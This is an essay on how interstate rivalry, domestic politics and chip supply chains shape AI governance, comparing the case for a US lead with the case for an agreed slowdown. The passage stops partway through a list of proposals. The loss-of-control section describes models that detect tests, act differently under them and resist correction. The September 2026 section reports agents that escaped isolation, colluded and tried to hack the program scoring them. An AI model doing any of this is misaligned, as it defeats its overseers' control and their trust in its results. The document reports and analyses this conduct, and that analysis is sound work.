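# How international rivalry, domestic politics and the world economy shape AI governance

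## The question, and the terms it is argued in

AI governance is the set of laws, norms, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It deals with harms from existing products and also with the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Governments and companies disagree about how to handle the transition to such systems. Some think it safest to develop them before a rival does, others want rivals to agree on limits, and many favor a mix of the two.

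Governments have fewer choices than the debate sometimes suggests. A government will hesitate over any policy that leaves it exposed to a hostile state. It may be unable to pass other policies at home, and some may work only with the help of the few countries that supply advanced chips. The question is which policies for transformative AI are feasible, given rivalry between states, domestic politics and the structure of the AI economy, and whether the feasible ones favour competition or cooperation.

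Whether a policy is feasible is a separate question from whether it is good. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes empirical research, which describes and explains the rules that emerge, from normative research, which judges those rules by standards such as democracy and justice. Feasibility is an empirical question, but whether a government should compete or cooperate is partly a normative one, because the answer depends on which dangers a person most wants to avoid.

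Developers create a large AI model through a training run, in which they run data through the model on thousands of specialised chips while software adjusts the model's parameters. One can measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose that several governments consider an agreed cap on the number of operations that any developer on their territory may use in a training run. They hope to slow the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Each of the political inputs affects whether they could do it.

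### Where the framing comes from

Much of this debate still uses the three research clusters that Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford University, set out in *AI Governance* (2018). The technical landscape covers what AI systems could do, how soon, and how hard it would be to make them safe. AI politics covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers pursue their conflicting interests. Ideal governance covers what these parties would build if they managed to cooperate. Dafoe compared the task to founding a city, which needs someone who knows the price and strength of steel, someone to deal with the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses, and someone to draw the master plan. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides by Dafoe, adds policy as a fourth cluster, for turning long-term goals into near-term action.

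Dafoe's 2018 agenda used "transformative" for AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and reserved "revolutionary" for AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Dafoe chose the lower threshold for "transformative" because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people, and researchers who waited for something that did might miss the start of a revolution. The arguments about racing and restraint mostly concern revolutionary AI.

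Dafoe divided AI politics into three areas. One, *domestic and mass politics*, covers how AI affects forms of government, jobs and inequality, and how public opinion affects AI. For instance, autonomous weapons might let a dictator repress a population without the consent of soldiers. Dafoe cites Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, as a warning about public opinion. American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to play down the launch to the public, but the United States still reoriented its technology policy within months.

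*International political economy* was meant to cover the production and distribution of wealth between countries. AI services cost a great deal to develop but little to provide to each additional customer, and customers supply data that improve the product. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Dafoe suggested that for reasons like these AI may be a natural global oligopoly, an industry that a few established firms continue to dominate. Countries without such firms would then have a motive to protect and subsidise their own AI companies, and countries with them might compete to tax them less.

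*International security* was to cover new weapons, the conditions under which states might take over or close off AI research, and the dynamics of a race. For Dafoe, a technology race is marked by large gains from being ahead, which give competitors a reason to give up other things they value, including safety, for a better chance of winning. Dafoe expected international security to crowd out the economic area as soon as AI offered a strategic military benefit. Much of the later disagreement about China follows the same division between security and economics, depending on whether people see AI mainly as a weapon or as an industry.

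The agenda also lists six conditions that would make cooperation more likely. The parties need to see a strong interest in an agreement, and it helps if they trust each other. They need to agree on what counts as compliance. They also need verification, an easy, fast and public way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. A party that complies should not suffer much if another cheats, for example because a cheat would take a long time to pull ahead. Other incentives to cheat should be weak. In 2018, Dafoe thought the last four conditions were harder to meet for AI than in other domains. He was more hopeful about the parties' interest in an agreement, if governments came to see racing as a threat to everyone's existence. He was also more hopeful about trust, because China and the West got on fairly well by the standard of past arms races.

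### What rivals could do with a cap

If one country holds its developers to the cap and a rival does not, the rival may end up with systems that the first country cannot match. Fear of this can make the cap fail even when both countries would prefer to keep it. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

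Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders. A person can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a state often cannot protect itself without acquiring the means to hurt other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary argued that it could only be for attack, because a superior German fleet would open Britain to invasion, while a British victory at sea would not open Germany to invasion. The Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British navy. Jervis attributes the quarrel only partly to misunderstanding, since the German fleet really was an instrument against Britain.

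How hard it is to escape such a trap depends partly on whether it resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, or a stag hunt, in which each prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to show restraint too. It also depends on what each side believes about AI. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe observed that a government may doubt that AI is strategically important and still have to worry about a rival who thinks it is. Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world drew the attention of security thinkers everywhere, though it was apparently an off-the-cuff comment to students about their science projects.

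Jervis explains why the dilemma is sometimes severe and sometimes mild mainly by the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance affects budgets. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. The balance also affects timing, because a frightened state has a reason to strike early if the first blow decides the war, and can otherwise wait.

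European leaders before 1914 had concluded from Bismarck's wars that attackers win quickly and easily, so they recruited allies in advance and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The case matters for AI because governments also have to guess whether attack or defence will have the advantage, and to act on that guess before the systems exist.

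How risky the cap looks depends on what a government guesses a lead in AI would let a rival do. If a modest lead would let its holder cripple a rival's defences, a small violation could be ruinous, and a cautious government would not rely on others' promises for its safety. If somewhat weaker systems can hold off stronger ones, a government can tolerate some cheating and respond when it finds out.

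Jervis's second variable is whether weapons for defence can be told apart from weapons for attack. If they can, a state can arm itself without frightening anyone. With AI, the two seem hard to tell apart. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the American planners who drew up proposals for international control of atomic energy could identify the production steps that made sense only for a country considering a bomb. But a powerful AI agent made for one task can often do another, more dangerous one. A cap on model size would therefore restrain a model meant for patching software as much as one meant for breaking into it.

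### What voters and firms could do to it

Even if the negotiators settle on a number, they still have to win support for it at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game, in which leaders must satisfy the foreign party and their domestic audience at once. A move that makes sense with one may be disastrous with the other.

Putnam's example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States to lift its controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy that foreign governments were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant until the end. Foreign pressure helped these factions prevail within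 their governments, which then carried out virtually the whole package. Putnam argues that neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic factions would have been enough alone.

Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the range of agreements that would win the necessary support at home. A deal is possible only where the parties' win-sets overlap. A negotiator with a small win-set may get better terms but runs a greater risk of getting no deal. American officials sought better terms this way when they reminded Panama that sixty-seven senators would have to accept a new canal treaty. The necessary support may also have to come from outside parliament. A trade union can wreck an austerity programme by withholding its cooperation, and in 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. A government without competitive elections can therefore also have to negotiate at home.

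Domestic politics could help or hinder the cap. Firms that plan to sell larger models would lobby against it, and voters who expect growth or cures from AI might punish a leader who signed it. But voters who fear AI might demand it, and officials who already wanted limits could use foreign pressure as Schmidt did. Firms could also move elsewhere. Tallberg and colleagues point out that AI developers operate across many jurisdictions and that states with lighter rules may gain a competitive edge, which gives every state a reason to weaken its own rules.

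Putnam also separates voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by cheating, from involuntary defection, in which it means to comply but cannot deliver. Outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart, and a clever cheat will try to pass off voluntary defection as involuntary. The two need different remedies. Good inspection might deter a government from secretly exceeding the cap, but it would not help a president who signed the cap in good faith and then lost the vote in the Senate.

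### What the suppliers of chips could do with it

Compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI, comes mainly from specialised chips. A cap would be easier to enforce if a few states could cut off the supply of chips to anyone who broke it. Their power to do so depends on chokepoints, which are stages of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny others access.

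The theory comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Businesses build central hubs because hubs are efficient or profitable, and governments later discover that they can use these hubs for coercion. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or restrict others' use of it (the chokepoint effect).

They trace both in the history of SWIFT, a cooperative of banks near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions relied on it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's data. SWIFT could hardly refuse, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under pressure from Washington and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned such services to listed Iranian institutions.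 SWIFT disconnected them, and major Iranian banks, including the central bank, lost access to the international payment system.

To have this power, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority, not just a hub on its territory. Farrell and Newman give the internet as a counter-example. The United States could gather information from the internet hubs on its soil but had no domestic institutions for demanding that they shut other countries out. Where several states share the hubs, they have to act together, as Europe and the United States did over Iran.

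How widely the idea applies is disputed. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, complains that commentators now describe almost anything as a weapon, and warns that a state that abuses its central position may lose it. In 2010 China withheld exports of rare earths, a group of industrial metals, to put pressure on Japan. The pressure appears to have worked, but it weakened China's leverage in the long term. Drezner expects such power to last longer where a technology requires massive fixed investment, because rivals then find it harder to develop alternatives. That would seem to favour the makers of advanced chips, at least for a while.

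A state in that position could gain or lose from the cap. Governments that wanted the cap enforced would need its consent, which would give it leverage. But the cap might also shrink the market for its best product, and each refusal to sell would give the customer another reason to build its own.

### Five positions

Five camps answer the question differently. The first wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, because it believes a secure lead would give them time to be cautious and keep authoritarian rivals from setting the terms. The second wants to slow down by agreement. Its advocates fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, and they think this could happen to the winner of a race as easily as to the loser. The third, proponents of mutual deterrence, expects states to restrain one another by threatening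 any project that promises a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The fourth doubts that there is a two-sided race, because it thinks China wants to use AI across its economy and is not racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The fifth wants other countries to have a voice in governing AI and a share of the gains, rather than leaving the matter to Washington and Beijing. These countries include middle powers, which have real influence over AI supply, markets or rules but do not lead in the most capable models. The camps disagree about whether racing benefits even the winner, whether export controls (laws that restrict the sale of listed goods, software or services abroad) can preserve a lead, and what voters and companies will tolerate. They also disagree about how significant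 the existing agreements between Washington and Beijing are, and whether anyone could verify a stronger one.

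## The case for staying ahead

People who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead in AI mean, in practice, ahead of China. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says in *2028* (2026) that China is the only other country with well-funded and highly talented companies working at the frontier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for staying ahead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Supporters make three independent arguments, about the danger of autocracy, the need for time to make AI safe, and the best moment to negotiate.

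### What an autocracy could do

The first argument has three premises. Whoever develops superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage over other states. A dictator could use it to make his rule permanent at home. And China, an autocracy, has a realistic chance of developing it first. If all three are true, democracies can protect themselves only by developing it before China does.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can give a decisive military advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to compress a century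 of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did. He thinks such a lead would even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

Not everyone believes this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on the premise. The company describes a contest with no finish line, in which it matters who gets each new capability first. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities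 and combine them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure further.

Aschenbrenner also argues that AI could make a dictator's rule permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who may refuse orders or change sides. He argues that robotic forces obedient to a single leader would end coups and popular revolts. Anthropic also thinks that AI could free a regime from depending on human enforcers, and points to the facial recognition and biometric records that Chinese security agencies already use in Xinjiang. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and prefers democracy because it leaves room to correct mistakes.

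In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to outbuild the United States and steal whatever else it needed. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Anthropic thinks China is much weaker in chips than that suggests. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and says that Chinese companies have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

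### How a lead buys time

The second argument is about accidents. At some point developers may need to slow down to make sure they can control what they are building. No government will want its developers to slow down if a rival would then overtake them. But a country that is well ahead can slow down for a while and still be ahead, without needing anyone else's agreement.

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its own systems safe. If its rival's pace didn't change, a country that stopped for six months would still have an 18-month lead, whereas one that started only two months ahead would end up four months behind.

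Aschenbrenner also compares a two-year lead with a two-month one. He imagines the leader "cashing in" part of its lead, either by waiting six months or by moving much of its compute to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The leader would have to do this during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes much faster.

A country can get a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei pointed out that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Export controls on chips widen the gap without reducing that time, so they partly avoid the trade-off between speed and safety. But Amodei said that the attempt "may be futile".

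Amodei had another reason for treating foreign competitors differently from domestic ones. A single law can bind every American developer, so each can take precautions knowing that the others must too, but no legislature can bind developers in both the United States and China.

Anthropic adds that a close race makes everyone less careful, since companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese companies take enough precautions. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results concern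 misuse by customers, though, and are weak evidence of which country would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

The argument also depends on a much larger lead than the United States had in May 2026. Anthropic estimated then that American models were at least several months ahead, and hoped that better policy could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. Even that lead would help only if it were long enough to solve the safety problem, and nobody knows how long that would take.

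### Bargaining from ahead

Some advocates of a US lead want an agreement with China, but only once the lead is secure. They reason that a treaty between near-equals would not last, because either side could gain permanent superiority by secretly breaking it for a few months. A government that knows it cannot win has less to gain from cheating and more reason to accept terms. On this view, a cap on training runs would be a mistake while the race is close but might be sensible once the United States is far ahead.

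Aschenbrenner compares an AI treaty to nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have made no difference. Agreements are less stable when they cut weapons to very low levels or when technology is changing quickly, because one side can then overwhelm the other with a crash programme. An AI treaty would have the same problem if a few months' lead in AI is decisive.

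He would instead have the United States win first and then offer other countries a deal. In *The Project*, another essay in the series, he models this deal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against signatories, which would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. Amodei has suggested a similar mix of force and reward. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his phrase "robust military superiority" together with his proposal to share AI's benefits with countries that support a democratic coalition.

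China might not accept the deal, because it would have to trust the promises of a state that could break them at will. This is an extreme form of the security dilemma. The deal is also hard to reconcile with the argument about autocracy. Aschenbrenner proposes guaranteeing China non-interference in its affairs, so the Communist Party would go on ruling the country, with some of the benefits of superintelligence.

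In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei supported talks with China but was not especially optimistic about them. He thought more collaboration might be possible if strong evidence emerged that AI systems were about to act against human interests. Such evidence would frighten both governments whether or not one was far ahead. Anthropic's 2026 paper puts more weight on relative strength, and holds that talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage.

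### Caution or dominance

People who want a lead so that they can slow down often sound like people who want dominance for its own sake, but the two groups would use a comfortable lead differently. If a safety law delayed American developers by six months, the first group would consider that a good use of the lead, while the second would consider the time wasted.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and made no mention of slowing down. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The term usually means AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, but the Commission defines it as AI that surpasses the best human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. The Commission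 wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which gives orders top priority. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Commissioner Michael Kuiken said it was critical for the United States to be the first mover and that the programme would have to work through contracts with companies.

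The Trump administration took a similar line in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance". *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attributes the plan to Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, three senior members of the administration. According to a White House page on the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. In the preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

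The plan would fund some safety research, both on interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, and on ways to control these systems. But it justifies this research mainly on national security grounds, since unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. It treats regulation mostly as red tape, and directs agencies that fund AI to consider how heavily a state regulates it.

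Aschenbrenner wants to win as much as the administration does, but he also expects the leader will have to slow down at critical moments. Anthropic's position is harder to classify. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, policymakers have closed the loopholes in export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and its companies have few customers outside autocracies. In the worse scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use more quickly in its economy and armed forces, and Chinese firms use cheap data centres to win customers in poorer countries.

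Anthropic says that the better scenario would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. But the lead is still growing in that scenario, which suggests that nobody is using much of it to slow down. The company asks policymakers to tighten controls on chips, stop Chinese companies from copying American models and promote American AI abroad. None of these measures would require an American developer to slow down, and the first two would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Amodei discussed slowing down again in a September 2026 essay.

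### Would the leader slow down?

A lead makes a pause possible, but the leader may prefer to go faster. Rendall and colleagues argue that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom in safety practices and regulation. Even if China were far behind, American companies would still be competing with one another, and politicians could still cite China as a reason not to regulate. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI laws were "absolutely correct" to say that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He meant this as a reason to widen the gap first, but opponents of regulation could make the same argument however wide the gap became.

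The leader may also struggle to tell how much time it has. Rendall and colleagues note that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. A country that is two years ahead but fears that it is only two months ahead will probably behave as if it were in a close race.

Amodei wants to use legislation to address competition among American companies. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could keep up with an intelligence explosion, and expects the government to bring the leading companies into a single project, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing. In *The Project* he imagines officials wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months after ambiguous safety results, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He is not confident that a government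 would handle this well, but thinks start-ups would do worse. Both approaches depend on a government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and the Commission's recommendation and the Action Plan's treatment of regulation offer little evidence that the US government does.

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) objects that talk of a national security race helps cause one. Aschenbrenner's essays imply the reply that American restraint would mostly waste time, because he expects the Chinese government to notice AI's importance anyway once the technology earns enormous revenues and starts to automate software engineering. Restraint might still affect how hard China competes, and Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet seem bent on a race to superintelligence.

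### Theft and attack

A lead in AI is easier to steal than a lead in shipbuilding, because anyone who copies a model's trained parameters has the model itself. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American companies' security was so weak that China could easily take their key algorithms, and that someone could explain the essentials in an hour's phone call. He also argued that the thieves would have the practical know-how they needed, since Chinese engineers already know how to train large models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that some secrets worth $100 million amount to a few lines of code. Theft would do the most harm if the leader had paused development to work on safety, because a less careful thief could then overtake it.

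Aschenbrenner proposes that the government guard AI development as it guards military secrets, with strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, secure buildings and physical protection for data centres. He doubts that any private company could resist Chinese intelligence on its own. If he is right, a lasting lead requires heavy state involvement in AI development.

A rival that expects to lose for good might also attack the leader's data centres. Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentive would be strong, which is partly why he wants to offer terms as soon as an American victory is clear. But a rival could see that moment approaching and attack before it arrives. Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would readily risk attacking another.

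### Power at home

A government strong enough to keep superintelligence away from foreign dictators might produce a dictator of its own. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself.

Aschenbrenner replies that leaving superintelligence to private companies would be worse, because a chief executive could use it to overthrow the government. He argues that the American armed forces already have the means to seize power, but long-standing institutions prevent them, including courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders. He would also require the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, since even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project.

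This reply conflicts with his own account of dictatorship. If robotic forces would free a Chinese leader from needing loyal soldiers, they would do the same for an American one, and a general's refusal would no longer protect anyone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that also favours a national project, concedes that traditional checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power, and proposes new safeguards modelled on the nuclear chain of command so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked. That model is not entirely reassuring, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

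Aschenbrenner also hopes allies would act as a check. He cites the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the main NATO democracies. Countries that supply the chip industry with essential goods could threaten to withhold them, which would give those countries some influence over Washington, at least until the United States no longer needed their help.

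## The case for slowing down by agreement

People who want an agreed slowdown share many fears with people who want a lead in AI. But they conclude that the leading states, above all the United States and China, should limit frontier AI together, because a race would endanger the winner as well as the loser.

### Three dangers of a race

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it may not be the United States. They think that if Americans keep talking as though a race were under way, China may feel compelled to compete, and the United States could then lose a race it helped to start.

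A race could also lead to war. It would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was falling behind might even let AI make launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. A deliberate attack on a rival's AI programme is less likely, but Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

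Loss of control has no precedent in earlier arms races. Training rewards an AI system for doing what its trainers want, but doesn't reveal why it behaves that way. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Tests don't reliably reveal a system's goals either, because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction. It could probably succeed, for example by spreading copies of itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running.

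Racing would leave less time to solve this problem, draw money and staff away from safety research, and make it harder for the two countries to work on it together. Nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A country can't escape this risk by finishing first, and their argument holds without certainty as long as the risk is large enough to outweigh what the country would gain by winning.

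### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of the case for racing to superintelligence and argue that they are reasons not to race. The premises are that the first state to develop superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, a state has to get past three barriers to win the race.

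The first barrier is the leader's rival, which will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack before it is complete. A rival would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. The second premise rules out a rival that doesn't understand the stakes. A project of this size is unlikely to stay secret. And a rival that expects to win must be close behind, so the leader can't count on winning. Katzke and Futerman imagine a government that hopes to avoid nuclear retaliation making a limited strike, perhaps a cyberattack.

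The second barrier is the system itself, since anything that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise other states could keep up. States therefore have little reason to race unless they expect fast growth, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control.

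The third barrier is the danger of dictatorship at home. A race would increase this danger because a hurried, secret project would leave the public little chance to object.

This argument works best against people who expect a decisive advantage, such as Aschenbrenner, and less well against Anthropic, whose case doesn't depend on one. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American goal of keeping a general technological lead over China.

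Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related argument in *Against racing to AGI*, which lists five possible catastrophes that could each kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI could seize power, or someone could seize power with it. One state could start a war to stop another. Rapid change could cause social systems to break down one after another, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they no longer run their own societies. These scenarios rest on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one gives little reason to dismiss the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. The plan to use a lead for alignment research mainly addresses the risk that AI seizes power.

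The first row of the table shows the payoffs when the case for racing is represented as a prisoner's dilemma. The second row illustrates how danger could change the game. It assumes that any race, even a one-sided one, carries a risk of catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 2 points.

| A country's own payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
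| Racing is safe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Any race costs both countries 2 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

In the first row, a country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the second, it still does better by racing if the other races, but it loses a point by racing if the other holds back. The second row is therefore a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, and an agreement can last if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they argue that no opponent is certain to race and that each country's behaviour affects the other's. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

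The result depends on how much danger governments see. If the penalty in the second row were less than 1 point, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that doesn't believe humans could lose control of AI will think it is playing the first game, and a rival that does believe it will have to take that into account. This is why Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China needs to become properly frightened too.

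### What the proposals would limit

Several proposals resemble the cap on training runs but differ in what they limit and for how long. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a global cap on computing power and a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight. A treaty drafted in 2025 would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades. Its drafters concede that it would mean giving up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, and that inspections might leak sensitive information.

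The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants a long slowdown with a planned end. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Life still changes very quickly in the scenario, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

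Under this scenario, Plan A, governments would control the large data centres and scarce chips that the most dangerous research is thought to need. Many companies and countries would also nearly catch up with the frontier, according to the summary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The aim is to make it unsafe for any state to break the deal by suddenly devoting a large data centre to building superintelligence.

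MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a short but complete stop that would begin later. A panel of experts would confirm that AI had passed a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. Besides loss of control, the convention would discuss questions such as how to keep democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police, who may claim resources in space, and how to treat AI systems that might be sentient.

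Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is milder. He would let companies keep training new models but limit how fast the models improve, and he hopes this would gain a year or two for safety work. Enforcement would begin with outside evaluators working inside the companies, and governments would join later. Both Amodei and MacAskill start with steps Americans can take alone, whereas the 2025 treaty and Plan A depend on verification between rivals, which is much harder to arrange.

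Limits on compute also become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A cap could therefore delay superintelligence, but people would still need to learn how to control it.

### September 2026

Until the summer of 2026, few heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown. In July, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test calculated their scores.

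In the incident, a large group of agents worked together towards something their developer had not asked for, which makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation. The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody, and it is not evidence that AI can overpower a government.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) treats the resignation as the start of a much wider public debate. Coxon's post had 172 million views by the time Mok wrote.

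Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for a slower pace and gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about that summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He stresses that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

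He asks companies and governments to take three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other companies.
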